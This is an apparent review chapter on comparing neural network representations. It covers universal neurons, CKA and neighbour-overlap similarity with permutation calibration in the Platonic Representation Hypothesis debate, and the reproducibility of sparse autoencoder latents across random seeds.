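The scores did not depend much on which model was used for comparison. For the universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the best-match score was on average 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to lie at similar depths, although the search allowed any layer.

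The high figure for GPT2-small surprised Gurnee and colleagues. They suggested that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, but left the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models differ in training data and in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Only the GPT2 models used dropout.

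### Why beating chance means little here

If the neurons in two GPT2-medium models were fully independent, the best of 98,304 candidates over 100 million tokens would have a correlation of about

√(2 ln 98,304 / 100,000,000) ≈ 0.0005.

This is somewhat too low for real text, because neighbouring tokens are related and so 100 million tokens contain fewer than 100 million independent observations. But even if each passage of 512 tokens counted as only one observation, the chance level would be about 0.01.

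Rare, strong activations also raise the largest chance correlation, which Fan, Shao and Zhou warn is sensitive to data with many extreme values. Suppose each neuron were active on just 100 random tokens out of the 100 million, always at the same strength. Two neurons that shared one of those tokens would have a correlation of 0.01, and a neuron would almost certainly share a token with at least one of the 98,304 candidates. That correlation is 20 times the value from the formula but still far below 0.5.

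Almost any real relationship would exceed a baseline this low. Two neurons might correlate at 0.05 only because both are slightly more active in computer code than in prose. That correlation is 100 times the chance level, but each neuron accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in the other.

Matches between single dimensions of the residual stream are also detectable but weak. *SharedSAE* (2026) matched these dimensions across language models over a window of 300,000 positions and found a median best correlation of 0.14 in absolute value. The formula predicts less than 0.01 for a few thousand independent candidates. The median is therefore many times the chance level, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation. Leaving out the few dimensions with extremely large activations did not change the median. Weak matches are expected because the stream's individual dimensions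 have no special status.

The rotated-basis baseline is more informative because it keeps the shared text and the other model's learned information. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and one of them matches the target perfectly. Each random mixture contains only a little of that neuron, so the best of 4,096 mixtures would correlate with the target at about √(2 ln 4,096 / 4,096), or 0.06, and the excess correlation would be 0.94. If the target instead follows a signal that dominates the whole layer, such as whether the text is code, the random mixtures would contain that signal too. Some would match the target about as well as any real neuron does, and the excess would be close to zero.

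### What the rotated baseline leaves open

A high excess correlation shows that the layer has a preferred basis, meaning that its individual neurons are special compared with random mixtures of them. It does not show that training gave the neurons their roles, because the baseline is a rotation of the same trained layer and so contains everything the model learned. Gurnee and colleagues do not report the same comparison on models with random weights. Their models had different starting weights, so the matches do not come from a shared starting point. However, both models received the same tokens, and a neuron that only reacts to one token can match one in the other model for that reason alone.

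A low excess correlation doesn't show that the other model lacks the feature, either. The baseline uses random mixtures of neurons, so it doesn't test whether the best possible mixture would match. If the second model spreads a feature over three neurons, it may have no single neuron that matches well, and a random mixture of thousands is unlikely to match well either. A weighted sum of the right three could still match perfectly, as the early layers studied by Li and colleagues suggest. The figure of 1 to 5 per cent therefore reflects how the models assign features to neurons, and is weak evidence of how much information they share.

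Gurnee and colleagues also found similarities between models without pairing their neurons. They used the weights to work out which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. In all five seeds of GPT2-medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years, became more common after about the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that suppress such a set became much more common instead. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Models can evidently have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths even when few individual neurons correspond.

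The threshold of 0.5 is another weakness, and the paper acknowledges that no principled threshold exists. An excess of 0.49 is practically the same as one of 0.51, and the scores have no natural gap at 0.5 that would justify dividing neurons into two kinds. The count of 1,253 is best read as the result for one threshold among many possible ones.

### What universal neurons respond to

The neurons above the threshold were often easy to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a simple label explained. In the largest family, each neuron responded to a particular word or part of a word, and most of these neurons were in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found a universal neuron that responded to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens starting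 with it. Other neurons tracked whether the previous token contained a comma, the position in the text, grammatical properties such as plurals, or topics such as places in Canada.

These examples come only from universal neurons, so they do not show how many other neurons would have been as easy to interpret. The researchers did compare the statistics of all neurons. Universal neurons usually had low activations and occasionally very high ones, as expected of a neuron devoted to one uncommon feature. The activations of the other neurons were much closer to a normal distribution, which a mixture of many unrelated signals tends to produce.

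Many universal neurons also seemed to be near duplicates of each other, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. Best-match correlation counts every duplicate as a success, because they can all match the same neuron in another model. The 1,253 neurons therefore probably represent a smaller number of distinct features. But few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, so some may behave alike on common inputs and differently on rare ones.

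### When universal neurons emerge and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same method to five seeds of GPT2-small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose with training and fell steeply as the threshold increased:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
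|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five, a far larger effect than 200,000 further training steps. The upward trend appears at every threshold, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The 5.71 per cent is also not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16 per cent for GPT2-small, because Nandan and colleagues scored the reference model against each of the other four separately and averaged the shares, while Gurnee and colleagues first averaged each neuron's score over all four. A neuron with a good counterpart in only one other model can pass the threshold in that single comparison but fall below it when its scores are averaged.

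The paper describes universal neurons as emerging early, but its first measurement comes a quarter of the way through training. By then, the share of neurons counted as universal at the 0.5 threshold was already 83 per cent of its value at 300,000 steps. Either most of the rise happened before that measurement or the agreement was there from the start. A measurement at step zero would have shown which, and would also have served as the untrained-network control that the paper lacks.

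More than 80 per cent of the neurons above the universality threshold at one measurement were still above it at the next. The figure exceeded 90 per cent in the last two layers and was lower in the early-middle layers. If universal status were reassigned at random each time, about 6 per cent would keep it. But a network's weights usually change less late in training, so most neurons, universal or not, might keep their roles over these intervals.

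Nandan and colleagues then ablated the universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero. This substantially changed the model's next-token probabilities and made its predictions worse, while ablating non-universal neurons had little effect. The difference was largest in the first layer.

The result shows that the universal neurons matter to the model, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because they are universal. The paper describes the comparison as removing all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94 per cent of the total. Removing that many would probably change the model's predictions a lot, but they barely changed, so the control group was probably much smaller. The paper does not give its size. Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons typically have large weights, so removing one would tend to disturb the output more even if it had no counterpart in other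 models. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons, chosen from the same layers and with weights of similar size.

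## Similarity scores for whole layers

Matching single neurons misses information that one network stores in one neuron and another spreads over many. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole layers, checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other, regardless of which neurons are involved. One of the best-known claims that networks converge rests on such similarity scores. But the scores can be high for unrelated networks if the layers are wide and the inputs few, or if researchers report only the best of many pairs of layers.

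### Two ways to compare layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities. A researcher runs *n* inputs through network A and subtracts each neuron's average activation. For every pair of inputs, she then takes the dot product of their activation vectors, which is large when A responds to both in the same way. She makes the same table for network B and measures how closely the two agree:

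CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²),

where *Kᵢⱼ* and *Lᵢⱼ* are the similarities of inputs *i* and *j* in A and B. The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, and its minimum is 0. The layers can have different numbers of neurons, because both tables have one row per input. The top of the fraction is also proportional to the cross-covariance energy, the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in A and every neuron in B.

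Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the inputs closest to each other, whereas CKA counts every pair, including pairs with nothing in common. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* nearest inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that appears in both lists. If four of the ten photographs nearest to a picture of a dog are the same in both networks, the overlap is 0.4. The score is the average over all inputs, and it depends on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

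### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data or kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world.

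Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each pair of models, they computed the overlap with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

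They expected convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also analysed an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. In that world, certain models that learn which observations occur together produce the same table of similarities, up to a constant, whether they are trained on images or text. This agreement would be far stronger than sharing one or two neighbours in ten.

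Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They preferred comparing nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but choosing a measure after seeing the results can create a selection effect. They reduced that risk by publishing results for several other measures in an appendix.

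### Why wide layers look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many of these scores rise with the size of the networks. Suppose two layers have *dₓ* and *d_y* neurons, and all their activations are independent with a variance of 1. The true covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other is zero. Measured on *n* inputs, it will be slightly above or below zero, and its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). Since there are *dₓd_y* pairs of neurons, the expected cross-covariance energy is

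*dₓd_y* / (*n* − 1).

For layers of 768 and 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, that is 3,145,728 / 1,023, or about 3,075. Dividing by the layers' own totals, as the CKA formula requires, gives an expected score of about 0.59 for two unrelated layers. Two such layers of 128 neurons each would score about 0.11. With 100,000 inputs, the score for the wider pair would fall to about 0.02.

Real neurons are correlated, which usually lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling: √(*p*_A *p*_B) / (*n* − 1), where *p*_A and *p*_B are the two layers' effective dimensions and *n* is the number of inputs. A layer whose variance is spread evenly over 50 directions has an effective dimension of 50, however many neurons it has. Two such layers would score about 0.05 by chance on 1,024 inputs.

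Width also inflates the scores of related layers. In an example from Gröger and colleagues, the true CKA, measured on unlimited inputs, could be 0.25, but the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two networks are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is also *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of layer width. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.0098. The highest overlap that Huh and colleagues found is about 16 times that.

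### Searching over pairs of layers

Reporting the best pair of layers raises the score for the same reason that a neuron's best match among thousands can look good by chance. If unrelated layers have an average score of *μ* and the scores vary around it with a typical size of *σ*, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected best of *M* pairs is at most

*μ* + *Cσ*√(log *M*),

where *C* is a constant. The scores do not have to be independent.

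Comparing every layer of a 12-layer network with every layer of a 32-layer network gives 384 pairs. For neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, *μ* is 0.0098 and *σ* is about 0.001, if we treat the inputs as independent. The best of 384 independent scores is typically about three standard deviations above *μ*, or roughly 0.013. Ten times as many pairs would add less than 0.001. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so picking the best pair probably raises the score by even less. The layer search therefore explains very little of an overlap of 0.16.

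Searching for the best score can matter more for CKA, because chance levels differ between layers and a deeper network is more likely to include a layer with a high one. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks with eight times as many neurons per layer as inputs. The best CKA score was higher for networks with 128 layers than for those with two.

### Calibration by shuffling

Their remedy is a permutation null that includes the layer search:

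1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *T*.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the captions no longer belong to the images. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *K* times, usually between 200 and 500.

The p-value comes from the rank of the real score among the shuffled ones:

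*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least *T*) / (*K* + 1).

If 9 of 500 shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, *p* is 10/501, or 0.02. If none do, *p* is 1/501, or 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of the similarity, so Gröger and colleagues also define a calibrated score. They put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as a threshold, *τ*. The calibrated score is

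(*T* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

or zero if *T* is below *τ*. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a larger model has a CKA of 0.66 with a threshold of 0.60. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

The search for the best pair of layers has to be repeated in every shuffle. In simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best still gave inflated scores. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset contains several photographs of each scene, the shuffle has to keep each scene's photographs together.

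### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
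| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | All pairs of inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (DINOv2 vision models only) | Activations after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | The ten nearest inputs | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | The hundred nearest inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that the global trend largely disappears and that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They called this second claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Scores from a version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs fell to about zero after calibration. The models therefore seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

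All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled pairs on both global and local measures. Calibration mainly weakened the tendency of more capable models to score higher, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 for ordinary CKA is substantial. The original argument also relied mostly on neighbour overlap, which calibration barely changed.

### Disputes over local and global agreement

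Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether the surviving agreement is local. Among only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent and may have little in common with it. They kept the same 1,024 query images but searched for neighbours in a collection of 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but the models share less than 1 per cent of their nearest neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

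In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison of local and global measures had mixed two questions. Neighbour overlap is local and compares which inputs are related, while CKA is global and compares how strongly they are related. To separate these questions, they used a global measure that does not depend on exact distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and calculated the share of links that two models have in common.

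After calibration, all 204 pairs of models were significant on this measure too, and the scores generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a moderate setting, where a 10 per cent difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, neighbour overlap kept 39.2 per cent of its original value and tree overlap kept 34.9 per cent. Stricter weights can only lower the scores, but they also flattened the trend with model size, which is better evidence that the models agree less on distances. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

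However, a spanning tree also reflects local structure. Shi and colleagues pointed out in a reply the following month that the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared. This may explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. Models usually shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap increased with model size.

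They also found a problem with the calibration of CKA. The threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which need not be the layer that produced the best real score. If that chance level grows faster than the real score, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models:

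| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. Their trends are also fragile because two of the families had only three model sizes each. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, leaving out a preparation step that limits extreme activation values reversed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the neighbour overlap result, which survived calibration, depends on how the activations are prepared.

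Shi and colleagues say the fall reported by Koepke and colleagues occurs at least partly because the test becomes finer as the collection grows. Both groups found that the overlap stays roughly stable if *k* grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues also compared Pythia models that differed only in seed, and the overlap between these models at *k* = 10 hardly changed as the number of inputs rose from 256 to 16,384. Agreement between seeds therefore seems to extend to much finer detail than agreement between vision and language.

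### Agreement without learning

Networks can beat a shuffled baseline because both were given the same bright and dark images, even if this produces only a weak correlation between them. Suppose two functions, neither of them learned, return the average brightness of a photograph and its average amount of blue. For two single numbers, CKA is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 gives a CKA of only 0.01. Yet with 1,024 photographs, fewer than 2 in 1,000 shuffles would give a CKA that high.

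Shared inputs do not always have this effect. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random noise to pairs of unrelated networks with random weights, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But noise has no bright and dark scenes or recurring objects, so this result is weak evidence about photographs or text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the more general point that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data it receives, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align.

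The significant results for all 204 pairs therefore don't show that learning produced the agreement. The trend with capability is better evidence, because a fixed property such as brightness would not obviously make better models more alike. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper. Separating the effect of capability from the effect of size would require a comparison with untrained networks of the same sizes, and Huh and colleagues included only one untrained network among their 78 vision models.

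### High scores without matching features

A high score for a layer also doesn't show that its individual features match. Rotating a layer's activations changes neither CKA nor neighbour overlap. The two networks described earlier that mix *x* and *y* differently would therefore score perfectly on both measures, even though no neuron in one has a full counterpart in the other.

CKA can also be high when most of the information differs, because directions with large variance dominate it. Koepke and colleagues found that three directions carried 80 per cent of the weight in the CKA between vision and language models. The rank correlation between the models' distances was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. The extra directions contained more than noise, since each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising as they were added.

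In an extreme case, two networks might share one feature with a variance of 100, while each has 99 features of its own with a variance of 1. If all these features are independent, the true CKA is 100² / (100² + 99), or 0.99, even though only 1 per cent of each network's features have a counterpart in the other.

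## Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same model

SAEs might avoid the limits of both neurons and layer scores, because a latent can combine many neurons and still stand for a single feature. But training an SAE involves random choices. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on model A and another on model B, and half the latents have no counterpart. The models may differ, or the two training runs may have divided up similar activations in different ways. To find out, she needs the reseeding ceiling, which is the match rate between two SAEs trained on model A with different random seeds. Any disagreement between those two must come from SAE training, because the model is the same.

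### One-to-one matching

Besides its decoder direction, each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how active it is on a given input. Like neurons, latents have no common order across training runs.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total cosine similarity. Their full rule has three steps:

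1. Find the best pairing by decoder directions.
2. Find the best pairing by encoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

The threshold is far above chance. The earlier formula gives a cosine of only about 0.16 for the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE and varied only the starting weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each had 42 per cent of their latents in common. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each had 30 per cent in common.

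Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each other SAE, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight, so some latents are much more reproducible than others. The curve that best fitted the results levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs the researchers trained, although nine is a small number to extrapolate from.

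The latents active on the most tokens generally had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest usually had none. Many unmatched latents still had good written descriptions, so a latent without a counterpart was not necessarily meaningless.

### What changes the match rate

These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents on each token and set the others to zero. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when they increased *k* or the total number of latents, and more when they trained for longer. Overlap was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. These results help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, had found that seeds shared more than 90 per cent of latents.

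In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and searched for every latent of one SAE in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs when matched by decoder direction alone, again with a threshold of 0.7. Many latents appeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

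They then compared several types of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Latents found in at least 95% of other SAEs | Latents found in at most 5% | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

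The SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible but explained less of the variance. A researcher could therefore raise the reseeding ceiling by choosing an SAE that describes the model less completely.

The effect of width was less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of latents found in at most 5 per cent of other SAEs fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

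In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of these unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the strict match rate was only 2 per cent with 5 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million. The SAEs trained on smaller samples reconstructed nearly as well, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's latents are reproducible.

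A penalty on the SAE's weights can also raise the match rate. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that passed the strict rule rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also shut down most of the latents, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 live in one setting. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage suggests. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar latents, but they did not test this.

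### Subspaces that recur when latents do not

An unmatched latent can mean that the second SAE missed something, or that it described the same part of the activations with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. In each SAE, the unstable latents lay mostly within a smaller subspace than the stable ones did. One SAE's main directions for this subspace captured another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the other SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE worked about as well on another.

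They reproduced the effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but their latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recoverable. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that the mechanism produces all the unstable latents in real models.

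The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often, but removing them still had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. A low match rate between seeds may therefore exaggerate how much of the model's important information the SAEs represent differently.

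Large subspaces overlap by chance, so these results also need a null baseline. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain about 59 per cent of the squared length of a typical vector. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) calculated such a baseline for a different group of latents, those most aligned with the direction in which activations vary most. In GPT-2, the subspaces spanned by these latents overlapped by 0.68 between seeds, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces. In Pythia-6.9B, where the group spanned only 114 of 4,096 dimensions, the overlap was 0.27, compared with 0.03 by chance. The Pythia-6.9B result is much stronger evidence of shared structure, although the overlap itself is lower.

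### Massive activations

Some instability comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often on the first token of a text. They can make one direction account for nearly all the variance in a layer. In the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, that direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the activation is *a* times a unit vector *v*. One SAE might have the latents

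0.5*v* + 0.87*u* and 0.5*v* − 0.87*u*,

where *u* is a unit vector at right angles to *v*. If both latents have activation *a*, the *u* parts cancel and the sum is *av*. A second SAE could do the same with a vector *w* at right angles to both *u* and *v*. Both reconstructions are perfect, but any latent from the first SAE has a cosine of only 0.25 with any latent from the second, so none match.

The example also shows why an L1 penalty makes SAEs more reproducible. The two latents have a total activation of 2*a*, while a single latent along *v* would have an activation of only *a*. The penalty therefore favours the single latent, which training can find from any seed.

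The latents that reconstruct the dominant direction make up only about 1 per cent of live latents, but they can badly distort a sample chosen by importance. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of a random 50. A researcher who examined only the top 50 would have concluded that SAEs on GPT-2 share about 5 per cent of their latents, when the figure for all live latents was 47 per cent. In Gemma-2-9B, the same selection would have overstated the overlap, because 92 per cent of the top 50 matched but only 58 per cent of all live latents did.

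Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the seven models where the top 50 latents had matched less often than the rest, their match rate rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. But the rate across all live latents remained at 44–68 per cent. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important latents often fail to match, but not why so many others do.

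### How the matching rule changes the rate

Studies use different rules to decide which latents match, and Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, define three of them. Suppose SAE A has two latents related to French text, A1 and A2, and SAE B has two as well. A1 has a cosine of 0.90 with B1 and 0.30 with B2. A2 has a cosine of 0.80 with B1 and 0.75 with B2. With a threshold of 0.7, the rules give different results:

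| Rule | What a match requires | Latents in A that match |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | The most similar latent in B is above the threshold | A1 and A2 |
| Mutual | Each latent is also the other's most similar | A1 only |
| One-to-one | The pair is above the threshold, and no latent is used twice | A1 and A2 |

If the cosine between A2 and B2 were only 0.20, A2 would still match under the one-way rule, but not under the one-to-one rule. The one-way match rate can also depend on whether the researcher starts from A or B.

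One-way and one-to-one matching often give similar results in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both on their GPT-2 SAEs, and 97.8 per cent of the latents that matched under at least one rule matched under both. Paulo and Belrose also found that almost the same share of latents matched with either method.

The strict rule can make a much larger difference. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. By one-way decoder matching, 48 per cent of the latents had a counterpart in another seed, but under the strict rule only 1.7 per cent did. The strict rule adds both one-to-one pairing and agreement between encoders, so these figures do not show which requirement caused the fall. Jedryszek and Crook also ignored the sign of the cosine, so latents that point in opposite directions could match.

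The strict rule would be much weaker without its threshold. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a latent can have the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings even when both cosines are low, because every latent has to be paired with something.

The choice of pairing rule may have less effect on how different methods rank. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several methods on the vision model CLIP, pairing latents once by decoder direction and once by how active they were on each of 50,000 images. The methods ranked in the same order under both pairings on each of three measures of consistency. None of these rules tests whether ablating the paired latents has the same effect on the model, which *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recommends reporting as well.

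The measured reseeding ceilings cover a very wide range, all with a cosine threshold of 0.7:

| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | Rule | Match rate between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | One-way, decoder | 75% |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten language models | 2,048 to 32,768 | One-way, decoder | 47–66% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Strict | 42% |
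| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Strict | 30% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma and Llama models, some of them pruned | 9,216 to 18,432 | Mutual, decoder | 1.1–3.9% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Strict | Under 2% |

The matching rule alone cannot explain this range. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million tokens. Borobia and colleagues trained on 1.5 million with a learning rate six times lower, so their SAEs may have moved less from their random starting points. There is no standard ceiling, so a study that compares models has to measure its own, with the same type of SAE, training procedure and matching rule as in the comparison.

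### Agreement from a shared start

If two SAEs begin with the same random weights, their latents may agree because of where they started. Suppose training turns each copy of a latent away from its starting direction by an angle *φ*, and the two copies turn in unrelated directions. The cosine between them will be about cos² *φ*. At 30 degrees it is 0.75, which passes the usual threshold of 0.7 even though the two SAEs have learned nothing in common. The cosine falls below 0.7 only when *φ* exceeds about 33 degrees.

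This problem affects results from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In 2024, Nikita Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match these SAEs across adjacent layers and reported positive results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on this. Adjacent layers may still share features, since each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, but the match rate does not show how much of the agreement comes from the model and how much from the shared seed.

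*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested the effect of a shared start directly. Archetypal SAEs restrict their decoder directions to mixtures of points taken from the data, and their developers had presented this restriction as a way to make latents more stable across seeds. They also start from the centres of clusters in the data, which are the same for every seed. When the researchers gave ordinary TopK SAEs this starting point without the restriction, the SAEs became even more stable than the archetypal ones:

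| SAE | Difference between seeds, vision model DINOv2 | Difference between seeds, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

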